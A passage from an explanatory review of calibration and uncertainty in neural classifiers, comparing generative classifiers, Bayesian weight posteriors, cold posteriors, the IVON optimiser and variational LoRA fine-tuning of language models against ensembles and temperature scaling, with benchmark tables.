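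Mundt and colleagues tried two detectors on each model. One is the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class gets 100% and highest when all classes get the same probability. The other uses distances in the code (or, for the ordinary network, in its last hidden layer). For each class, they averaged the codes of the correctly classified training pictures and fitted a curve to the largest distances from that average. They then rejected new pictures whose distances were extreme by this standard. With the thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the models rejected these shares of unfamiliar inputs:

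| Unfamiliar inputs | Detector | Ordinary | Variational | Variational with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Entropy | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Distance | 31% | 32% | 89% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Entropy | 49% | 72% | 56% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Distance | 77% | 85% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Entropy | 24% | 44% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance | 39% | 47% | 93% |

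The random code made the class probabilities somewhat less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Adding the decoder improved them on house numbers but made them worse on Japanese characters, where the variational classifier rejected 72% of inputs without a decoder and only 56% with one. The decoder's benefit was large and consistent only for the distances. To obtain it, a user has to run a separate check on the code, because most of the improvement does not show up in the reported probabilities. Even with the best model, a check on entropy failed to reject 61% of the house numbers.

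A likely reason for the better distances is that the decoder has to reconstruct the picture from the code, so the code must keep more of what makes a house number different from clothing. A code used only to separate shirts from shoes can discard those details, and a house number may then end up among the shoes. If this is right, the variational bound may not be essential. Testing a non-random code with a decoder would have separated the effect of reconstruction from that of the variational bound, but Mundt and colleagues did not do this.

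The advantage also depended on the training data. For models trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, the distance check rejected 25% of the digits without the decoder and 71% with it. For models trained on handwritten digits and tested on clothing, it rejected 99.9% of the clothing images without the decoder, which left almost no room for improvement, and 96.6% with it.

Monte Carlo dropout increased the share of house-number images that the variational classifier rejected by entropy from 29% to 48%. Adding the decoder produced a smaller gain. With both dropout and the decoder, the classifier rejected 50% of the images by entropy and 95% by distance. The study does not report calibration error, so it does not show whether any of these changes affected the probabilities on familiar pictures.

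### Shortcuts and accuracy under shift

Generative classifiers have a better record on shifts that leave the labels valid. A discriminative classifier can learn a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not always elsewhere. In CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, very few blond people are men, so a network can use signs of gender to predict hair colour and then fail on blond men. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* compared the two approaches on four image datasets and one text dataset. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data, then on shifted data or on the group with the lowest accuracy:

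| Dataset | Standard training, ordinary test | Generative, ordinary test | Standard training, hard test | Best other discriminative method, hard test | Generative, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite pictures) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
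| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy on all five hard tests, though by only half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, it was 8 points more accurate than standard training in the worst group, but 11 points less accurate on ordinary data.

The paper's explanation is that once a discriminative model uses a shortcut to classify most examples confidently, the loss on those examples is almost zero, so the model learns little else. A generative model has to keep improving its description of the whole input. In the text experiment, the gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) faded during discriminative training but not during generative training.

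The text experiment also includes the cleanest comparison, because each training objective used the same architecture and number of weights. Predicting the label from the text gave 35.7% accuracy in the worst group, and adding a general model of the text left it at 35.4%. Modelling the text given the label raised it to 61.4%. This model was autoregressive and had an exact likelihood, so the benefit does not require a variational bound. The image comparison is less well matched, because the diffusion models had 395 million weights and the smallest ordinary networks had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did not close the performance gap.

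Simulations in the same paper show that the advantage depends on the data. They compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, with logistic regression on data with one reliable feature, one shortcut and many irrelevant features. Linear discriminant analysis did better when the reliable feature varied little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.15), and worse on both ordinary and shifted data when that feature varied more (0.6).

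All of these results concern accuracy, and a diffusion classifier can pick the right label without giving sensible probabilities. Higher accuracy does lower the maximum possible average overconfidence. In the worst group of Waterbirds, that maximum was 67.8 percentage points for the standard classifier and 20.6 for the generative one. The study did not measure the actual overconfidence of either classifier.

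## Benchmarks of variational inference over network weights

There are many more calibration figures for models with a variational weight posterior than for generative classifiers. In 2019, variational inference over weights worked on small networks but failed on large ones, and averaging several separately trained networks gave better results. Newer training methods have made it practical for large networks, usually with much lower calibration errors than ordinary training, but few of the recent studies compare it with temperature scaling.

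### From a distribution over weights to a prediction

The standard method has three steps:

1. Choose a simple distribution q(w). Usually this is the mean-field form, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ for each weight, so there are twice as many numbers to learn.
2. Fit it by maximising the variational bound, with the KL term multiplied by a number λ, which is 1 in the standard bound. Each training step draws one set of weights, w = m + σε, where ε is random noise, and adjusts m and σ to improve the result for that draw.
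3. To classify an input, draw several sets of weights, run the network with each set and average the class probabilities.

Suppose three draws give these probabilities for cat, dog and fox:

| | Ordinary photo | Odd photo |
|---|---|---|
| First draw | 94%, 4%, 2% | 90%, 6%, 4% |
| Second draw | 90%, 7%, 3% | 12%, 84%, 4% |
| Third draw | 92%, 4%, 4% | 60%, 9%, 31% |
| Average | 92%, 5%, 3% | 54%, 33%, 13% |

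On the ordinary photo the networks agree, so averaging changes little. On the odd photo their confidences are 90%, 84% and 60%, which average 78%, but the averaged prediction has a confidence of only 54%. The averaged prediction can never be more confident than the networks are on average, because each network gives the winning class at most its own highest probability. Averaging can therefore correct overconfidence, but if the networks were already calibrated, the averaged prediction tends to be underconfident.

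A flat average can also arise when every network is unsure. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dayton, Schizas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to tell this apart from disagreement between the networks, which is to subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The difference measures disagreement, and so epistemic uncertainty. It is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36 nats for the odd photo and about 0.003 nats for the ordinary one.

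Monte Carlo dropout follows the third step but not the first two. It has a variational interpretation, but it trains only one set of weights and does not directly optimise the bound over a chosen q(w). The main non-variational alternative is the deep ensemble, which averages several networks trained from different random starts. These networks can reach quite different solutions, whereas a simple q(w) usually describes only the neighbourhood of one. However, an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training and storage as a single network.

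### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model’s Uncertainty?*, compared these methods on images, text and online advertisements. They also tested temperature scaling and cheaper versions of the variational and dropout methods that add randomness only at the last layer. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they used 16 types of corruption at five levels of intensity, which gives 80 altered versions of each test set. These are the ECEs across the altered versions:

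| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Variational | 0.064 | 0.187 | no result | no result |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
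| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The variational method did best on handwritten digits (MNIST). It had the lowest accuracy on the normal test set, but the best Brier score by a wide margin on digits that were rotated or shifted a long way. On CIFAR-10 it clearly improved on the ordinary network. Compared with temperature scaling, its median ECE was slightly worse, but its median Brier score was better (0.363 against 0.392).

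For the CIFAR-10 result, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block of the network variational, removed batch normalisation and changed the activation function, so the variational network also differed from the others in design. They could not get the full method to work well on ImageNet or on the recurrent networks they used for text. On the advertisements, a set of 37 million examples, the variational model had an ECE of 0.254 at every quartile of shift. Training had evidently failed, since about a quarter of the examples were positive and a model that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would score about the same.

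Ensembles had the best results on most measures. Size alone does not explain this, because networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy shift. Most of the gain came from the first five members. On the advertising data, however, dropout had a lower median ECE than ensembles (0.085 against 0.100) and a better Brier score under the heaviest shift.

This benchmark is good evidence that the variational methods of 2019 were hard to scale. It is weaker evidence about weight uncertainty in general, because a poor result could come from the optimiser, the simple shape of q(w) or the Bayesian posterior itself.

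### Cold posteriors

A year later, a study raised doubts about the posterior itself. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a sampling method that does not force the posterior into a simple shape. They drew weights from

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T), with U(w) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − log p(w)

At T = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior. A lower T concentrates it on the weights that fit best, as if every training example had appeared 1/T times and the prior were correspondingly sharper. This temperature acts on the weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which acts on the class scores.

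For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaging over the posterior at temperature T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single ordinary network. Accuracy and NLL improved greatly once T fell below 0.1, and cooling also improved the Brier score and ECE. For a classifier of film reviews, the best T was between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called these sharpened distributions "cold posteriors". They noted that researchers using variational methods had already done something similar by setting the KL weight λ below 1, with published values from 1/2 to 0.00001.

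They looked for an error in their sampling and found none large enough to explain the effect. T = 1 was best on small networks with artificial data, as it must be in theory. The prior seemed a more likely cause. Untrained networks drawn from it assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. But changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a more exact sampler that needed far more computation and ran on 512 specialised processors. At T = 1, their Bayesian networks outperformed both ordinary training and deep ensembles. They attribute the cold-posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which they did not use. The formula for U(w) treats all the altered copies of a picture as a single example. Lowering T gives the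 data more weight and may partly make up for this.

Other work suggests several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect using each of the three factors in its title separately. Curated datasets tend to include only pictures with clear labels, so the labels contain less noise than the model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the T = 1 posterior underfits. This is compatible with the other explanations, since a bad prior and undercounted data could both cause underfitting.

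Odgers and colleagues' explanation is that mean-field posteriors spread predictions too widely on familiar inputs. This cannot account for the original result, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use a mean-field approximation, but it may add to the effect in variational models.

The dispute weakens the case for trusting a weight posterior without checking it, though it does not show that Bayesian averaging is useless for calibration. Tuning λ or T on held-out data means adjusting one number to improve predictions, much as temperature scaling does, so a temperature-scaled network is a fair baseline. Izmailov and colleagues found that even with more exact inference, their networks generalised surprisingly poorly to shifted data, although they detected unfamiliar inputs well. They also found that deep ensembles came closer to the exact sampler's predictions than standard variational inference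 did. The ensembles of 2019 may therefore have done best partly because they approximated the Bayesian average better.

### A variational optimiser for large networks

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON, an optimiser that trains a variational posterior at nearly the cost of Adam, a standard optimiser. Earlier methods learned m and σ by separate gradient steps, and the random draws made those gradients noisy. IVON instead calculates σ from the curvature of the loss. At each step it

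- draws weights w from q and computes the gradient of the loss there,
- estimates the curvature for each weight as gradient × (w − m)/σ², and adds this to a running average h,
- moves m against the gradient, with smaller steps where h is large, and
- sets σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)), where N is the number of training examples and δ is the weight decay.

With 50,000 examples and a δ of 0.0002, a weight with h = 0.5 gets a standard deviation of 0.006, and a weight with h = 0.01 gets 0.044. Weights that strongly affect the loss therefore vary little between draws. Storing h takes no more memory than the running scale Adam keeps for every weight.

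The table compares IVON with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). "Mean weights" is a single network with every weight set to its mean, m, and "averaged" is the average prediction over 64 draws of the weights.

| Data and network | ECE, SGD | ECE, mean weights | ECE, averaged | NLL, SGD | NLL, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.917 | 0.869 |
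| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 | 1.083 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 | 1.204 | 0.884 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 | 1.811 | 1.528 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 1.989 | 2.017 |

In the first four rows, IVON was also 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than SGD. Most of the calibration gain came from averaging over random draws at prediction time. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 with mean weights was worse calibrated than the SGD network. In Variational Classification and Pilot, by contrast, the improvement came from training.

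The last row is an exception to the paper's statement that IVON improves accuracy and uncertainty on all datasets. The ResNet-20 has only 272,000 weights and was right about half the time. It was well calibrated before averaging, which tripled its ECE, probably by making it underconfident.

Shen and colleagues also compared IVON with other Bayesian methods on CIFAR-10, again with a ResNet-20:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
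|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.040 | 0.288 |
| Older variational method (Bayes by Backprop) | 91.1% | 0.053 | 0.289 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.008 | 0.242 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.008 | 0.219 |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.6% | 0.014 | 0.198 |
| Ensemble of five IVON models | 94.4% | 0.029 | 0.179 |

The older variational method was worse calibrated than SGD, consistent with its poor reputation. Dropout and IVON have the same ECE, which is close to what sampling noise alone would produce on 10,000 test images, so NLL is the better measure here. IVON has the best NLL of the single models, but both ensembles do better. Combining five IVON models improved accuracy and NLL but raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.029, as expected when averaging models that are already calibrated.

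None of these tables includes a temperature-scaled network. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet reached an ECE of 0.013 on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, which fits a single number, while IVON's 110-layer network reached 0.030. IVON had the better NLL (0.884 against 1.044), but its network was also about 3.6 points more accurate. A direct test would fit a temperature to the SGD networks in the IVON study. Temperature scaling would also need only one pass per prediction, compared with IVON's 64.

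### Fine-tuned language models

Since 2024, researchers have tested these methods mainly on language models. Training a full posterior over billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so they usually combine variational inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them as the product of two thin matrices, so only those matrices need a distribution. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 this way. Compared with AdamW, a common version of Adam, IVON raised accuracy by 2.8% and lowered the ECE by 4.6%.

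A larger study followed, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, with Llama-3.2-3B and six sets of commonsense questions. It included two Bayesian rivals. BLoB learns a variational posterior for one of the two LoRA matrices, while the Laplace method trains as usual and then fits a normal distribution around the result. These are averages over the six sets:

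| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| Laplace | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 10.9% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, averaged over draws | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| IVON, averaged over draws | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |

IVON had the highest accuracy, while BLoB had the best-calibrated probabilities, with about half of IVON's ECE. In the IVON models, the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest variance were also set to zero, which improves calibration according to the study, so IVON's calibration may not be due entirely to the variational objective.

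The AdamW baseline was extremely overconfident. On the smaller WinoGrande set, where each question has two possible answers, it was right 70.3% of the time with an ECE of 28.8%, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%. Its NLL there was 3.27, whereas giving both answers 50% every time would score 0.69. Averaged IVON was also worse than 0.69, at 1.04, while BLoB (0.67) and Laplace (0.60) did better. Almost any method that lowers confidence will look good against such a baseline, and Cong and colleagues did not report a temperature-scaled version of it.

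Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, compared variational methods with ensembles on a set of science questions, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The variational method BLoB, with ten draws, had an ECE of 3.6% and an NLL of 0.40. A deep ensemble of three models had 9.9% and 0.83, and dropout had 12.4% and 1.11. This reverses the 2019 ranking. One likely reason is that all members of a fine-tuned ensemble start from the same pretrained model, so they disagree less than networks with different random starts. However, the ensemble was small, and many of the paper's figures, including those for these three methods, come from earlier papers by different groups.

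The new method in that study, a non-variational ensemble, did about as well as BLoB. It splits each weight matrix into fixed directions and their strengths (the singular values), then trains 16 sets of strengths. Its ECE was 3.8% and its NLL was 0.43. With 2,376 test questions, the difference in ECE from BLoB is too small to matter.

On images, limiting what fine-tuning could change improved calibration by itself. A single vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 6.2% when fine-tuning could change all its weights and 1.1% when it could change only the strengths. A deep ensemble of four had an ECE of 3.9%, though it was more accurate and had a better NLL. Dropout lowered accuracy on all four image datasets that Turkoglu and colleagues tried.

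In their results on pictures of pet breeds, averaging made calibration worse. After very short training, a single network had an accuracy of 81.4% and an ECE of 8.6%, while a deep ensemble had an accuracy of 89.2% and an ECE of 13.3%. The ensemble's ECE is higher than its error rate of 10.8%, so at least part of it must come from underconfidence, and probably nearly all of it does.

### Intervals that were too narrow

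The variational models above were mostly better calibrated than ordinary networks, but all of them were classifiers. In *Probabilistic neural transfer function estimation with Bayesian system identification*, Wu, Valera and colleagues (2024) used a variational network to predict a quantity instead: how strongly neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to a picture. One dataset had 103 neurons and only 1,600 training pictures, a case where weight uncertainty ought to be useful. With all the training data, the variational network had a better log-likelihood than a dropout network, an ensemble of five and several ordinary networks.

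The researchers then checked the coverage of the predicted intervals, meaning the share of recorded responses that fell inside them. Coverage was below the nominal level for both the variational and the dropout network, so both were overconfident.

A narrow variational posterior is one possible cause, and tuning may have made it narrower. Wu and colleagues chose the weight λ of the KL term by how well the network predicted responses. The best value was 0.1, which is equivalent to counting each training example ten times. If the data outweigh the prior, this weighting shrinks the posterior standard deviation to about a third of its value at λ = 1, and the predicted intervals shrink too. Choosing λ by coverage might have led to a larger value and worse predictions.

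The intervals may also have left out the noise in neurons' responses, which vary each time an animal sees the same picture. The spread between sampled networks does not include this noise. For example, if uncertainty about the weights has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 2, 90% intervals based only on the weights will contain about 54% of the responses. The authors suggest an unsuitable prior or likelihood as the cause. The variational network made good predictions, and only a direct check of its intervals showed that they were unreliable.

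### Relevance to generative models of the input

Every classifier in these benchmarks is discriminative. Ovadia and colleagues left out generative models because different modelling assumptions would have made a fair comparison difficult. IVON's good results and the failures of 2019 are therefore not evidence either way about whether diffusion classifiers are calibrated.

Models with a weight posterior use the variational bound only for training, and each sampled network computes its class probabilities with an ordinary softmax. They therefore avoid the unequal gaps that can distort a diffusion classifier's probabilities. More training data reduces uncertainty about the weights but does not necessarily make those gaps equal.

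Averaging the predictions of several separately trained diffusion classifiers would also give a prediction less confident than the individual classifiers are on average, for the same reason as with the three networks at the start of this section. This could reduce overconfidence caused by limited data or by random errors in the bound, but it would not correct an error that all the models share, such as a bound that is always looser for the same class. Glazunov and Zarras tested their Bayesian autoencoders only on detecting unfamiliar pictures, not on the calibration of class probabilities.
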